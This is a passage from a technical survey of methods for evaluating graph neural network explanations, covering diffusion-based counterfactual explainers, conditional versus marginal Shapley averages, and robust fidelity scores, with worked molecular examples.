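D4Explainer can also search for a model-level explanation, a graph that typifies a whole class. Chen, Wu and colleagues train its network without the counterfactual loss and use the full sequence of denoising rounds. In each round, D4Explainer draws at least 20 candidate graphs, keeps the one to which the GNN assigns the highest probability of the target class, and adds noise to it for the next round.

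With six nodes, the resulting graphs reached an average probability of 0.832 for the target class on Mutag, against 0.523 for XGNN, an earlier method based on reinforcement learning. With five nodes on BA-3Motif, the averages were 0.997 and 0.632. However, these graphs are much smaller than the average Mutag molecule, which has 30 atoms, and the average BA-3Motif graph, which has 22 nodes. Choosing the highest score in every round also favours graphs on which the GNN is overconfident. A GNN that labels most small fragments "cycle" would give almost any of them a high score for that class.

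*Discrete Diffusion-Based Model-Level Explanation of Heterogeneous GNNs with Node Features* (2025) extends the idea to graphs with several types of nodes. It trains a separate DiGress model for each graph size, generates node features with a second diffusion model, and discards graphs with edges between node types that are never linked in the data. It still chooses the graph with the highest class score.

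### ICExplainer

Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *Generating In-Distribution Counterfactual Explanation for Graph Neural Networks*, argue that D4Explainer does not capture the distribution of the input graphs well enough. Their method, ICExplainer, uses the same edge flips and the same type of denoising network, but gives the network a summary of the original graph, $Z$, in addition to the noisy graph and the noise level. An encoder like the VGAE's computes $Z$ from the intact input.

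The loss has three parts:

$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{dist}}+\mathcal L_{\text{inf}}+\lambda\,\mathcal L_{\text{pred}}$$

The first term is D4Explainer's distribution loss, except that the prediction now also depends on $Z$. The second is the usual VGAE loss, which trains the encoder. (The paper defines $\mathcal L_{\text{inf}}$ as a quantity to maximise but adds it to a loss to minimise, presumably by mistake.) The third rewards a high probability for the desired class.

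With $Z$, the network can recover the original graph even when noise has destroyed most of its edges. This would be a leak in a completion generator, but it helps generate counterfactuals because an accurate record of the input lets the network make smaller changes.

The table gives the share of predictions each method flipped, which the paper calls validity, with the share of edges changed in brackets. CF² learns a mask over the existing edges and can only delete them.

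| | Tree-Circles | Tree-Grid | BA-2motifs | MUTAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNNExplainer | 0.475 (0.184) | 0.476 (0.399) | 0.369 (0.384) | 0.167 (0.207) |
| PGExplainer | 0.254 (0.158) | 0.468 (0.402) | 0.364 (0.146) | 0.324 (0.209) |
| CF² | 0.578 (0.132) | 0.695 (0.131) | 0.492 (0.369) | 0.760 (0.459) |
| ProxyExplainer | 0.628 (0.127) | 0.795 (0.203) | 0.575 (0.096) | 0.370 (0.087) |
| D4Explainer | 0.905 (0.107) | 0.883 (0.273) | 0.789 (0.200) | 0.684 (0.104) |
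| ICExplainer | 0.975 (0.067) | 0.935 (0.081) | 0.937 (0.107) | 0.843 (0.049) |

ICExplainer flipped the most predictions on every dataset. On MUTAG its flip rate was 0.843, against 0.760 for CF², 0.684 for D4Explainer and 0.370 for ProxyExplainer. But CF² deleted nearly half of the edges. In a molecule with 20 bonds, it would change about nine bonds, compared with about two for D4Explainer and one for ICExplainer. ICExplainer's lead over CF² on MUTAG almost disappears when measured by the average drop in the original class's probability (0.630 against 0.617, with a standard deviation of 0.047 for ICExplainer).

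These results may not carry over to the large mutagenicity dataset, because Chen, He and colleagues cite the source for the older set of 188 compounds when they refer to MUTAG. They describe drawing whole edges, but they do not say whether their flips hold up under the rounding test that D4Explainer did badly on.

### Factual explainers in a counterfactual test

GNNExplainer, PGExplainer and ProxyExplainer look for edges that support the current prediction. To compare them with ICExplainer, Chen, He and colleagues deleted the edges that each ranked highest and checked whether the prediction flipped. The D4Explainer paper treated its baselines the same way. This test puts the three explainers at a disadvantage, because a correct explanation of the current prediction may not show how to reach another class.

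On BA-2motifs, a house consists of a square and a triangle that share an edge. Deleting the shared edge leaves a five-node cycle, the motif of the other class. But an explainer that gives all six edges of the house the same high rank does not single out that edge, and deleting all six leaves a graph with no motif. Deletion cannot turn a cycle into a house, because a house has one more edge.

A method that could flip only one of two equally common classes would score at most 0.5. CF² scored 0.492, with no variation between runs. This is consistent with flipping only one class, but the paper does not report results for each class. ProxyExplainer scored 0.575, which suggests that deletion can also flip some graphs in the other direction, presumably because the GNN misclassifies what remains of the graph.

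Molecules raise similar problems. If a molecule has two nitro groups and an explainer correctly highlights one, the GNN would still predict "mutagenic" from the other after the highlighted one is removed. In a harmless molecule, no deletion can create a nitro group. ProxyExplainer's 0.370 on MUTAG is therefore not evidence that it finds the wrong edges. It ranked the edges of the chemical groups well on the large mutagenicity dataset.

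### Distribution measurements and ablations

ICExplainer has the lowest summed MMD on all four datasets. The sums are 0.084 on Tree-Circles, 0.161 on Tree-Grid, 0.081 on BA-2motifs and 0.163 on MUTAG, where D4Explainer's is 0.231 and ProxyExplainer's 0.168. On MUTAG the separate distances are much less clear:

| | Node degree | Clustering | Spectrum | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGExplainer | 0.003 | 0.001 | 1.074 | 1.078 |
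| CF² | 0.269 | 0.000 | 0.009 | 0.277 |
| ProxyExplainer | 0.089 | 0.001 | 0.079 | 0.168 |
| D4Explainer | 0.179 | 0.001 | 0.052 | 0.231 |
| ICExplainer | 0.096 | 0.000 | 0.067 | 0.163 |

PGExplainer has the smallest degree distance and CF² the smallest spectral distance, even though CF² deletes 46% of the edges. ICExplainer is best only on the sum of the three distances, where it leads ProxyExplainer by 0.005, with no margin of error given. Smaller edits also score better on MMD, so part of ICExplainer's advantage may come from changing fewer edges, whether or not those changes are plausible. A fairer comparison would hold the number of changed edges constant.

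The ablations in the main paper vary the depth of the denoising network, the size of $Z$, the type of encoder and the weight $\lambda$. Replacing the GCN encoder with a GIN lowered validity on MUTAG from 0.843 to 0.782, still above every other method. Raising $\lambda$ should produce more flips, but on BA-2motifs it eventually worsened the results, which Chen, He and colleagues attribute to counterfactuals that stray from the data. None of these experiments removes $Z$. The comparison with D4Explainer comes closest, but the two methods also differ in prediction loss and tuning.

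### Changing atoms and bond types

Chemists often want to know what would happen if one chemical group replaced another, which means changing atoms as well as bonds. *Graph Diffusion Counterfactual Explanation* (Bechtoldt and Bender, 2025) used a diffusion model that can change both. The method adds a limited amount of noise to the input, then removes it while steering the model towards a target property. In a test on drug-like molecules, the target was a particular balance of solubility in fat and water. With 10 steps of noise, 59% of the outputs were valid molecules, and 32% of those reached the target. With 100 steps, only 16% of the outputs were valid, but 50% of those reached the target.

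Their 2026 method, GDCE-I, is designed to avoid unnecessary changes. The sampler chooses each atom or bond type by adding a separate random number to each option's log-probability and taking the option with the largest total. GDCE-I finds random numbers that would reproduce the input exactly, then reuses them with a different target class. Suppose a bond has a probability of 0.7 and the recorded numbers are 0.2 for "bond" and 0.5 for "no bond". The totals are −0.16 and −0.70, so the bond stays. It also stays if the new target lowers its probability to 0.6. At 0.5, the totals are −0.49 and −0.19, so the bond disappears.

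For each method, Bechtoldt and Bender checked whether a counterfactual that flipped the first GNN's prediction also flipped that of a second, separately trained GNN. A counterfactual that works only on the first may exploit a quirk of its weights. They then checked whether the counterfactual was a chemically valid molecule. The table gives the share of all mutagenicity graphs that passed each successive test.

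| | Flips the GNN | Also flips the second GNN | Also a valid molecule |
|---|---|---|---|
| CF² | 62.2% | 51.0% | 50.8% |
| XPlore | 92.2% | 58.6% | 5.0% |
| D4Explainer | 13.8% | 13.2% | 12.0% |
| GDCE-I | 97.0% | 88.6% | 74.4% |

XPlore's results show that a high flip rate is weak evidence of realism. The validity test may be unfair to XPlore, though, because XPlore does not predict bond types and Bechtoldt and Bender made every added bond a single bond. CF²'s results show that chemical validity is also weak evidence of realism. CF² deleted about 60% of the bonds, yet nearly all of its successful flips were still chemically valid. Deleting a bond cannot give an atom too many neighbours, so a molecule broken into fragments can count as valid.

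Recording the random numbers contributed little to GDCE-I's scores. With new random noise, the same model flipped every prediction, and 87.6% of the flips also changed the second GNN's prediction. Bechtoldt and Bender also expect that modelling the data distribution won't help on synthetic graphs with planted motifs, the kind of dataset on which D4Explainer and ICExplainer scored highest.

### Counterfactuals as evidence about a subgraph

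If detaching the nitro group changes the GNN's prediction to "not mutagenic" and the new molecule is realistic, the original prediction depended on that group being attached in this molecule. Fidelity plus measures a similar dependence. This result does not show that the group would produce the same prediction in other molecules. Testing that requires completions that keep the group and change its surroundings.

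The changed part may also be much smaller than the important part. On Benzene, GDCE-I made 74.9% of its flips without adding or removing an edge, often by replacing one carbon in the ring with nitrogen. The GNN's prediction presumably depends on the whole ring, and replacing any of the other five carbons would have broken the ring just as well. When D4Explainer closes a cycle in a tree, the edges that change the prediction are not in the original graph, so they cannot belong to its explanation subgraph.

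A generator can also change features that don't affect the GNN's prediction. GDCE-I's diffusion model learns what molecules in each predicted class look like. If nitro groups usually come with rings, the model may remove the ring along with the nitro group, even if only the nitro group affects the prediction. Undoing the changes one at a time and rerunning the GNN each time would identify the ones that matter.

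Large edits can easily hit the right motif by chance. Bechtoldt and Bender took 116 molecules with a nitro group on a benzene ring that the GNN had classified as mutagenic. GDCE-I flipped the classification of 115, and 93.0% of its counterfactuals altered this motif, which they regard as strong evidence that the method recognises it. But across the test set, GDCE-I changed about 11% of the atoms and added or removed bonds equal to 34% of the original number. If half of the bond changes were deletions, independent random edits at these rates would also alter at least one of the motif's nine atoms or nine bonds about 93% of the time. This baseline is rough because real edits are not independent, but the 93.0% cannot be interpreted without a baseline.

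A more direct test of the nitro group is to prevent the generator from changing it, count how many more edits are then needed to flip the GNN's prediction, and repeat this with other subgraphs of the same size. If protecting the nitro group added many more edits than protecting three ring atoms did, the GNN would depend more on the group than on that part of the ring.

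## When the completion supplies the evidence

A completion is meant to give the explanation subgraph realistic surroundings without affecting the subgraph's score. But if the subgraph usually occurs with another feature that the GNN relies on, a good generator will add that feature, and the subgraph's score will include the feature's effect. Fang and colleagues raised this objection in 2023 against scores that use a generator. Better training does not help, because a generator that has learned the data more accurately adds the other feature more reliably.

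### Chlorine and the amino group

Fang and colleagues give an illustration, not a measurement, from the large mutagenicity dataset. The amino group (NH2) can make a molecule mutagenic and chlorine does not, but molecules with chlorine in this dataset reportedly always have an amino group too. A generator that has to complete a carbon–chlorine bond therefore tends to add an amino group. The GNN then predicts "mutagenic", and the score makes chlorine look like the reason.

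Some invented numbers show the size of the effect. Suppose that 30% of all molecules carry an amino group, but 90% of those with chlorine do. The GNN ignores chlorine and gives a probability of 0.95 for "mutagenic" if the amino group is present and 0.05 if it is absent. The conditional average, which draws surroundings that fit the chlorine, and the marginal average, which ignores it, are then

$$0.9\times0.95+0.1\times0.05=0.86,\qquad 0.3\times0.95+0.7\times0.05=0.32$$

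The GNN's average output over all molecules is also 0.32, so the marginal average correctly shows that chlorine makes no difference. With the conditional average, chlorine scores only 0.09 less than the amino group, which scores 0.95 with both averages.

The same association makes the amino group look unimportant when an evaluator removes it. If the chlorine stays and nothing else in the molecule predicts the amino group, the generator puts the group back 90% of the time, so the average output falls only from 0.95 to 0.86. The table also gives Shapley values, calculated with chlorine and the amino group as the only two features.

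| | Chlorine | Amino group |
|---|---|---|
| Score when kept alone, conditional | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| Score when kept alone, marginal | 0.32 | 0.95 |
| Drop on removal, conditional | 0 | 0.09 |
| Drop on removal, marginal | 0 | 0.63 |
| Shapley value, conditional | 0.27 | 0.36 |
| Shapley value, marginal | 0 | 0.63 |

Deleting the masked part of the graph instead of completing it is not safe either. In the illustration by Fang and colleagues, the GNN also predicts "mutagenic" for the carbon–chlorine bond alone, this time because the fragment is unlike any training graph.

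They also tested DSE, the generator-based score of Wu and colleagues, on the mutagenicity data. They ranked six explainers by recall, the share of reference edges each one found. DSE put 10 of the 15 pairs of explainers in the same order as recall did, and plain deletion matched recall on 11. Completion therefore brought no improvement on the dataset the example comes from. But a difference of one pair means little, and a poor generator could have produced the same result.

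### True to the model or true to the data

Researchers who explain models of tabular data have debated the same choice since at least 2019. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) argues for the marginal average. Its simplest example is a model with two binary inputs that are always equal and are 1 half of the time. The model returns the first input and ignores the second. For the input (1, 1), the conditional Shapley values are 0.25 for both features, while the marginal values are 0.5 for the first and 0 for the second.

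Their general argument separates a property of an object from the entry that represents it in a program's input. Two properties may go together in the world because they share a cause. In the computer, anybody can change one entry and leave the others alone, and the output depends on nothing but the entries. To find out what an entry contributes, one should therefore set it by intervention, which cuts its link with the other entries:

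$$\mathbb E\big[Y\mid do(X_S=x_S)\big]=\mathbb E\big[f(x_S,X_{\bar S})\big]$$

The right-hand side is the marginal average. The argument requires no knowledge of what causes what outside the computer.

Janzing and colleagues support the causal argument with experiments on linear models, in which the marginal values came closer to the correct contributions. But they define a feature's correct contribution as its coefficient times its distance from the mean, which is exactly the marginal Shapley value of a linear model. This definition builds the result into the experiments, so the causal argument has to be judged without them.

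Frye and colleagues make the best case for the conditional average. Two models that agree on every realistic input make the same decisions, even if their formulas differ. The conditional average gives both models the same explanation because it runs them only on realistic inputs. The marginal average can give them different explanations based on inputs that neither model will ever receive, where their outputs may be arbitrary. A developer can exploit this to hide a model's dependence on a sensitive feature, as Frye and colleagues did with their income classifier.

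They also show what the conditional average measures when a model is very good. If $f$ equals the true probability of the label, $p(y\mid x)$, then

$$v(S)=\int p(x_{\bar S}\mid x_S)\;p(y\mid x_S,x_{\bar S})\;dx_{\bar S}=p(y\mid x_S)$$

The score is then the probability of the label given the kept part. Using data from a survey of drug use, Frye and colleagues trained a separate model for each of the 1,024 subsets of the ten features. For each feature, the average gain in accuracy from adding it agreed with its conditional Shapley value for the single original model.

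Conditional averages can also make it hard to tell which group a GNN uses. Suppose a second GNN responds to chlorine instead of the amino group, with outputs of 0.95 and 0.05 as before. The conditional average for chlorine is 0.95 for this GNN and 0.86 for the one that ignores chlorine. If the two groups always occurred together, these averages would be identical. The marginal averages differ much more, at 0.95 and 0.32. Treating the two networks alike is a failure for anyone who wants to know which group each one uses, although Frye and colleagues count it as a virtue.

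Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the choice depends on the purpose. For example, an applicant refused a loan wants to know about the bank's model. Chen and colleagues trained a model to predict loan defaults, ranked each applicant's features by marginal and by conditional Shapley values, and set up to ten of the highest-ranked features to their average values. Following the marginal ranking lowered the predicted risk much more, because the conditional ranking credited features with little or no effect on the model's output.

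A biologist may care more about the mechanism behind the data than about the model. For this case, Chen, Janizek and colleagues took measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They then fitted a lasso, a linear model that tends to select one gene from a correlated group and drop the others. The conditional ranking recovered more of the 40 genes because it also gives credit to genes that the lasso had dropped. But a linear model that spreads its weights over correlated genes did about as well with marginal values. Fitting that model took seconds, while preparing the conditional calculation took six hours.

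Researchers continue to disagree over whether to use marginal or conditional values. *shapr* (2025), a paper on a software package for conditional values, warns that marginal values can mislead when features depend strongly on each other. *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (2025) cites the opposite problem, that conditional values fail to separate correlated features to which the model responds differently. According to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026), recent releases of TreeSHAP, a widely used program for models built from decision trees, use the marginal average by default. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still calls the matter a controversy, but misstates which side Frye and colleagues take.

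Both warnings are right, because the two averages answer different questions:

| | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Conditional average | What does the GNN predict, on average, for realistic molecules that contain this subgraph? |
| Marginal average | What does the GNN predict, on average, if somebody puts this subgraph into surroundings chosen without regard to it? |

A test of faithfulness asks what the network itself uses, so the second question is more relevant. But Janzing and colleagues assume that one can set one input and leave the rest alone, which is true of tabular data. In naphthalene, two rings share a bond, so keeping one ring and taking the other atoms from a random molecule produces something chemically odd. A low marginal score may then reflect the odd molecule rather than the subgraph.

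### How often a language model restores the evidence

Pham and colleagues measured an effect in text similar to the small drop for the amino group. They trained classifiers on film reviews, sentence pairs and questions about reading passages. They scored each word by deleting it and, separately, by averaging over the ten replacements to which BERT assigned the highest probability. Those ten accounted for 81% to 92% of the probability.

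BERT's first choice was the original word 49% of the time in the reviews, 59% in the sentence pairs and 65% in the reading passages. In those cases, BERT gave the original word an average probability of between 0.81 and 0.86. A word restored with probability 0.81 can have an importance of at most 0.19 on the probability scale. BERT also restored 41%, 43% and 69%, respectively, of the words that people had marked as important, so the problem isn't limited to filler words.

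The table compares the two methods. The classifier's last layer turns its internal representation into a prediction, so randomising that layer should change the explanations.

| | Deletion | BERT average |
|---|---|---|
| Marked words found, film reviews (higher is better) | 61% | 52% |
| Marked words found, reading passages (higher is better) | 29% | 6% |
| Accuracy after retraining without the top 10% of words (lower is better) | 74.6% | 76.2% |
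| Accuracy after retraining without the top 30% of words (lower is better) | 67.9% | 66.5% |
| Scores that change sign when the last layer is randomised (higher is better) | 71% | 62% |

The retraining and randomisation figures are for the film reviews, where the intact classifier had an accuracy of 92.6%. The BERT average did worst on the reading passages, which are by far the longest texts at about 300 words each, so their context reveals the most about a missing word. The methods nearly tied in retraining. Of the six retraining tests Pham and colleagues ran, only the one without the top 10% of words, shown above, gave a statistically significant difference. Agreement with human markings is also weak evidence of what a classifier uses. The best evidence for the flaw is therefore the restoration rate, together with the weaker response to randomisation.

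Filling LIME's much larger gaps with BERT's single most likely words did help. After retraining without the top 30% of words, accuracy was 70.8% with the filled version of LIME and 77.5% with the original. LIME removes so many words that BERT has less context for restoring the original ones.

Pham and colleagues considered leaving the original word out of the average. In the chlorine example, drawing only completions without an amino group would raise the drop on removal from 0.09 to the full 0.90. But when BERT is almost certain of the original word, the other candidates are implausible, and using them would produce the kind of input the method was meant to avoid.

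### When rare evidence disappears

A generator can also favour common patterns too much. One that always produces the most likely surroundings adds an amino group to every chlorine, so chlorine scores 0.95 instead of 0.86. If only 40% of molecules with chlorine carried the group, the correct conditional average would be 0.41, but the same generator would never add the group and chlorine would score 0.05. The generator thus treats each association as either certain or absent. Wu and colleagues' completions of film reviews may have had a mild form of this problem, since they looked more typical than real reviews.

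Even a perfect generator can hide rare evidence. In the outlier test of Frye and colleagues, the first five of 20 features don't match the rest in 1% of cases, and these five are the correct explanation. But when all five have the value 1, the other fifteen do too in 99% of cases. An accurate generator given only the five features will therefore nearly always produce an ordinary data point, and the correct explanation scores about 0.01.

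Shapley values avoid this, because they also measure what the five features add when the others are present. Removing the five also reveals their effect. If the evaluator keeps the other fifteen features and redraws the five, the conflict disappears and the output falls from 1 to about 0.01. However, redrawing the fifteen and keeping the five has the same effect, so the drop doesn't identify which group is anomalous. The same difficulty could arise with a bank's GNN when an account makes ordinary transfers to the wrong partners, because nothing suspicious remains once a generator has given the account ordinary partners.

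### Balancing the classes

In the chlorine example, training the generator on equal numbers of mutagenic and harmless molecules makes the error larger, even though the error comes from associations in the training data. Suppose that molecules are mutagenic if and only if they have an amino group. Balancing raises the share of molecules with an amino group from 30% to 50%, so each one counts 5/3 times as much as before, and each molecule without one counts 5/7 times as much. Among molecules with chlorine, the share with an amino group then rises from 90% to 95%, and chlorine's score rises from 0.86 to 0.91.

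To remove the association, the evaluator would also have to balance the classes among the molecules with chlorine. Chlorine would then score 0.50, the same as the average over the balanced dataset, and would correctly appear irrelevant. But this requires a separate adjustment for every subgraph evaluated. It also requires enough molecules with chlorine and no amino group, and there are none if the two always occur together, as in the original illustration.

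Wu and colleagues gave their generator class labels. When they removed the loss that groups graphs by class, prediction error on handwritten digits rose from 0.910 to 1.314, so class information helps completions reproduce the GNN's original output. But this may be because the generator adds evidence for the class, such as a second house in graphs of the class "house".

*Don't be fooled* (2023) proves a related result about methods that score features. If a method uses the predicted class to choose which features to show, it can leave out features that are evidence against that class, making the class look more likely than it is. A generator trained with class labels could similarly leave out surroundings that contradict the label.

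### Random subgraphs as a control

An evaluator can also complete random subgraphs of the same size and subtract their average score from the explanation's score. Cohen and colleagues included random maps in their image tests for a similar reason.

This control works well against leaks. Suppose the generator has access to the original molecule and restores its amino group 90% of the time, whichever subgraph it receives. A random subgraph then scores 0.86, the same as chlorine. The difference of zero shows that the score did not depend on chlorine.

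Subtracting the score of a random subgraph does not help if chlorine itself prompts the generator to add the amino group. The random subgraph might be a carbon–carbon bond of a kind that nearly every molecule contains, and its completions would score about 0.32. Subtracting that score still leaves chlorine with 0.54 and the amino group with 0.63.

A stricter control would use subgraphs as closely associated with the mutagenic class as the explanation is, but it would wrongly discount the amino group along with chlorine. For a very accurate GNN, the conditional average equals the probability of the label given the subgraph, so any two subgraphs matched in this way get the same score.

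### Reporting both averages

Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist that asks authors to state the assumptions behind their scores, including what replaces the missing features. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* goes further by calculating both kinds of Shapley value for the same income prediction task. For graphs, one could calculate the second value by attaching the explanation to the complement of a random molecule, as MixupExplainer does.

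In the chlorine example, the conditional and marginal averages are both 0.95 for the amino group, but 0.86 and 0.32 for chlorine. Two high scores are good evidence that the subgraph is enough to produce the prediction in many surroundings. A high conditional score with a low marginal score is harder to interpret, because the generator may have supplied the evidence, or the random surroundings may have been so unrealistic that the GNN's predictions were unreliable.

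An evaluator can often settle this by looking at the individual completions. Among 50 completions of chlorine, about five should lack an amino group. These are realistic molecules, and the GNN gives each of them a probability of 0.05, so chlorine is not enough. An evaluator who saw only the average of 0.86 would miss this. The standard deviation of 0.27 is a warning sign, since it is zero for the amino group, whose completions all score 0.95. The evaluator still has to notice what the low-scoring completions lack, which is easy when it is one amino group but harder if the GNN relies on a pattern that no chemist has named.

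If chlorine never occurs without an amino group, all 50 completions contain an amino group, the standard deviation is zero, and chlorine scores 0.95. No realistic molecule can then show which of the two groups the GNN uses. The only way to find out is to run the GNN on a molecule with chlorine but no amino group. Such a molecule is outside the training distribution, so the answer would be somewhat uncertain.

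## Methods that limit the shift without generating a completion

Several methods limit distribution shift without a generator. They alter the original graph only slightly, retrain the GNN on altered graphs, or change what a mask does inside the network.

### Light damage outside the explanation

Fang and colleagues, who raised the chlorine objection, proposed a score called OOD-resistant adversarial robustness (OAR), which grew out of research on attacks against neural networks. A hypothetical attacker may add or delete edges anywhere except between two nodes of the explanation. The more changes the attacker needs to alter the predicted class, the better the explanation. If an explainer wrongly returned two ring bonds of the nitro molecule, the attacker could delete both nitrogen–oxygen bonds and lower the probability of "mutagenic" from 0.92 to 0.30. If the explainer returned the nitro group,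 deleting all seven other bonds would lower the probability only to 0.85.

As the second case suggests, a good explanation may leave no successful attack to count. Finding the smallest attack is also hard when one exists. OAR therefore measures how much random damage changes the prediction:

1. Train a VGAE on the dataset.
2. Keep the explanation and delete edges at random from the complement, until a fixed share $R$ of the graph's edges is gone.
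3. Run the GNN on the damaged graph and record the probability $y_i$ of the original class.
4. Run the VGAE on the same graph and record its reconstruction loss $L_i$.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 and take a weighted average of the probabilities.

$$w_i=\frac{1/L_i}{\sum_j 1/L_j},\qquad s=\sum_i w_i\,y_i$$

A score $s$ close to the original probability means the complement hardly matters. Fang and colleagues' definition also allows added edges, but their algorithm only deletes them, so it cannot detect that a GNN relies on the absence of a bond.

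The weights should reduce the influence of unrealistic graphs, which a VGAE trained on real graphs reconstructs badly. Suppose three damaged versions of the nitro molecule give probabilities of 0.90, 0.91 and 0.60, with losses of 10, 12 and 30. The weights are then 0.46, 0.38 and 0.15, and the score is 0.86, compared with a plain average of 0.80. The correction is mild. Because the loss is a negative log-probability, the decoder gives the third graph a probability about 485 million times lower than the first, but its weight is still a third as large.

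A simplified version, SimOAR, omits the VGAE, keeps $R$ small and takes the unweighted average. Fang and colleagues justify this by observing that graphs with the same number of deletions usually get similar losses. But OAR also deletes the same number of edges in every draw, so its weights should be nearly equal and the two methods should give similar scores. Yet the published scores often differ considerably. Different values of $R$ could explain this, but the paper does not report them.

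OAR handles the chlorine example better than a generator does, though only by a narrow margin. In a molecule with 31 bonds, including one to chlorine and one to an amino group, each draw deletes three of the 30 bonds outside the explanation. If the explanation is the carbon–chlorine bond, the amino group loses its bond in 10% of draws. With the earlier outputs of 0.95 and 0.05, chlorine scores $0.9\times0.95+0.1\times0.05=0.86$, and the amino group scores 0.95. These are the same as the earlier conditional averages. But every other irrelevant bond now also scores 0.86, whereas an ordinary carbon–carbon bond scored only 0.32 with a generator. Subtracting the score of a random bond therefore correctly reduces chlorine's score to zero.

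### Robust fidelity

Zheng and colleagues apply light damage to both kinds of fidelity. They start from an information-theoretic definition, under which an explanation is good if, once we know that a graph contains it, the rest of the graph tells us little more about the label. Ordinary fidelity often conflicts with this definition, so they delete only a random part of what it deletes. For an explanation $S$ with complement $\bar S$, the scores for one graph are

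$$\mathrm{Fid}_{\alpha_1,+}=f(G)_y-\mathbb E\big[f(G\setminus D)_y\big],\qquad \mathrm{Fid}_{\alpha_2,-}=f(G)_y-\mathbb E\big[f(S\cup K)_y\big]$$

The random set $D$ contains each edge of $S$ with probability $\alpha_1$, and $K$ contains each edge of $\bar S$ with probability $\alpha_2$. Setting $\alpha_1=1$ and $\alpha_2=0$ gives ordinary fidelity. The defaults are $\alpha_1=0.1$ and $\alpha_2=0.9$, so in both scores each edge that can be deleted has a 10% chance of deletion.

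In the nitro molecule, the output is 0.92 with both nitrogen–oxygen bonds, 0.60 with one and 0.30 with neither. If the explanation is the nitro group, 81% of draws for robust fidelity plus delete nothing, 18% delete one bond and 1% delete both:

$$0.92-(0.81\times0.92+0.18\times0.60+0.01\times0.30)=0.064$$

Suppose each of the other seven bonds lowers the output by 0.01, which matches the 0.85 for the nitro group alone. The four scores are then:

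| | Nitro group | Two ring bonds |
|---|---|---|
| Fidelity plus | 0.62 | 0.02 |
| Robust fidelity plus | 0.064 | 0.002 |
| Fidelity minus | 0.07 | 0.67 |
| Robust fidelity minus | 0.007 | 0.069 |

The robust scores rank the two explanations in the same order, but on a scale about a tenth as large. They have an advantage when the GNN handles isolated fragments poorly. If the GNN gave every isolated fragment an output of 0.35, ordinary fidelity minus would be 0.57 for both explanations. Robust fidelity minus would hardly change, because computing it almost never involves running the GNN on an isolated fragment.

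SimOAR and robust fidelity minus are nearly the same calculation. Both keep the explanation, delete a few other edges at random and average the output. SimOAR deletes a fixed number of edges and returns the average, while robust fidelity minus randomly keeps or deletes each edge outside the explanation independently and returns the difference between the average and the original output.

The small scale causes practical problems. A single draw of robust fidelity plus for the nitro group has a standard deviation of 0.135, so a standard error of 0.01 takes about 180 draws, roughly as many as the earlier example needed completions. With only two bonds, an evaluator could work through all four cases instead. The scores also combine badly. *A Survey of Explainable Graph Neural Networks* (2022) merges the two kinds of fidelity by taking the harmonic mean of fidelity plus and one minus fidelity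 minus. If robust fidelity plus is 0.064, this mean is 0.120 whether robust fidelity minus is 0.007 or 0.069, a tenfold difference.

Removing only a small part of the explanation can also understate the importance of redundant evidence. Suppose a molecule has two nitro groups, the explanation contains both, and the GNN's output falls from 0.92 to 0.30 only if both groups lose a bond. This happens in 3.6% of draws, so robust fidelity plus is 0.022, although removing the whole explanation would lower the output by 0.62.

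Deleting only a few edges does not eliminate the shift either. In a molecule with 31 bonds and a two-bond explanation, robust fidelity minus deletes 2.9 bonds on average, and it deletes at least one in 95% of draws. The method assumes that the GNN's errors grow gradually as more edges are deleted, but Fang and colleagues point out that a single edge can move a graph far from the training distribution. The evaluator must still choose between deleting an edge and silencing its message, a choice that Di Mauro and colleagues showed can change a fidelity score.

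Proszewska and Siddharth (2026), in *AIMing for Standardised Explainability Evaluation in GNNs*, adapt the idea to comparisons between different GNNs. They count how often the predicted class stays the same in random subgraphs that contain the explanation, and how often it changes in random subgraphs without it. Counting class changes avoids comparing probabilities from networks with different output scales, but it misses drops in probability that leave the predicted class the same, such as a fall from 0.92 to 0.60.

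### Retraining the network on damaged graphs

An evaluator can also adapt the GNN to altered graphs instead of limiting how much the graphs are altered. *GInX-Eval* deletes the edges that an explainer ranks highest, fine-tunes the GNN on the reduced graphs, and measures its accuracy on test graphs with the same kind of deletions. A large fall in accuracy suggests that the explainer found informative edges.

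The paper checked this procedure on BA-HouseGrid, a synthetic dataset whose classes differ in whether a graph contains houses or grids. It compared the true explanations with random rankings and with an inverted ranking, in which uninformative edges are removed first. Without fine-tuning, accuracy fell even with the inverted ranking, so the drop was weak evidence that the removed edges were informative. After fine-tuning, removing edges in the inverted order no longer reduced accuracy.

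However, the fine-tuned network has new weights and may use different evidence. Suppose that molecules are harmful exactly when they contain an amino group, and that the original GNN relies only on this group and is always right. Suppose also that 27% of molecules contain both chlorine and an amino group, 3% only the amino group, 3% only chlorine and 67% neither. If every amino group were deleted, the original GNN would classify every molecule as harmless and be right for 70% of them. A fine-tuned one could learn to use chlorine and be right for 94%, so deleting the correct explanation would seem to lower accuracy by 6 percentage points instead of 30. If the two groups always occurred together, accuracy after fine-tuning would not fall at all, and the only group the original GNN uses would look irrelevant.

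The deletions can also reveal the label. If an explainer cuts the bond to every amino group but leaves the atoms in place, an isolated nitrogen atom still identifies the mutagenic molecules. A fine-tuned GNN can learn this and keep its full accuracy.

*F-Fidelity* (2024) avoids this second problem by fine-tuning on random masks before any explainer is involved, so one fine-tuned network can be used for every explainer. It then scores explanations with random partial removals, as robust fidelity does, and limits their size so that they resemble the masks from fine-tuning. The paper tested the method on deliberately degraded explainers, whose correct ranking is known in advance, but used images, time series and text instead of graphs.

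Random masks can still change what the network relies on. In the same invented dataset, suppose fine-tuning hides each group with probability 0.1. Of the molecules with chlorine visible but no amino group visible, 47% are mutagenic, because the mask has hidden the amino group in some of them. Of those with neither group visible, about 1% are mutagenic. A well-trained network would learn these probabilities and use chlorine as backup evidence, whereas the original GNN gave 0.05 in both cases. The two networks would agree on the class of nearly every intact molecule, so comparing them on ordinary test graphs would hardly reveal the difference.

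### A surrogate for weighted edges

Chen, Ni and colleagues retrain the GNN for a different purpose. Their substitute network, or surrogate, is meant to give reliable outputs while an explainer searches with fractional edge weights. Training alternates between the explainer and the surrogate:

1. Train an explainer on the current network and keep its top-ranked edges, 90% of them in the first round, 70% in the second and 50% in the third.
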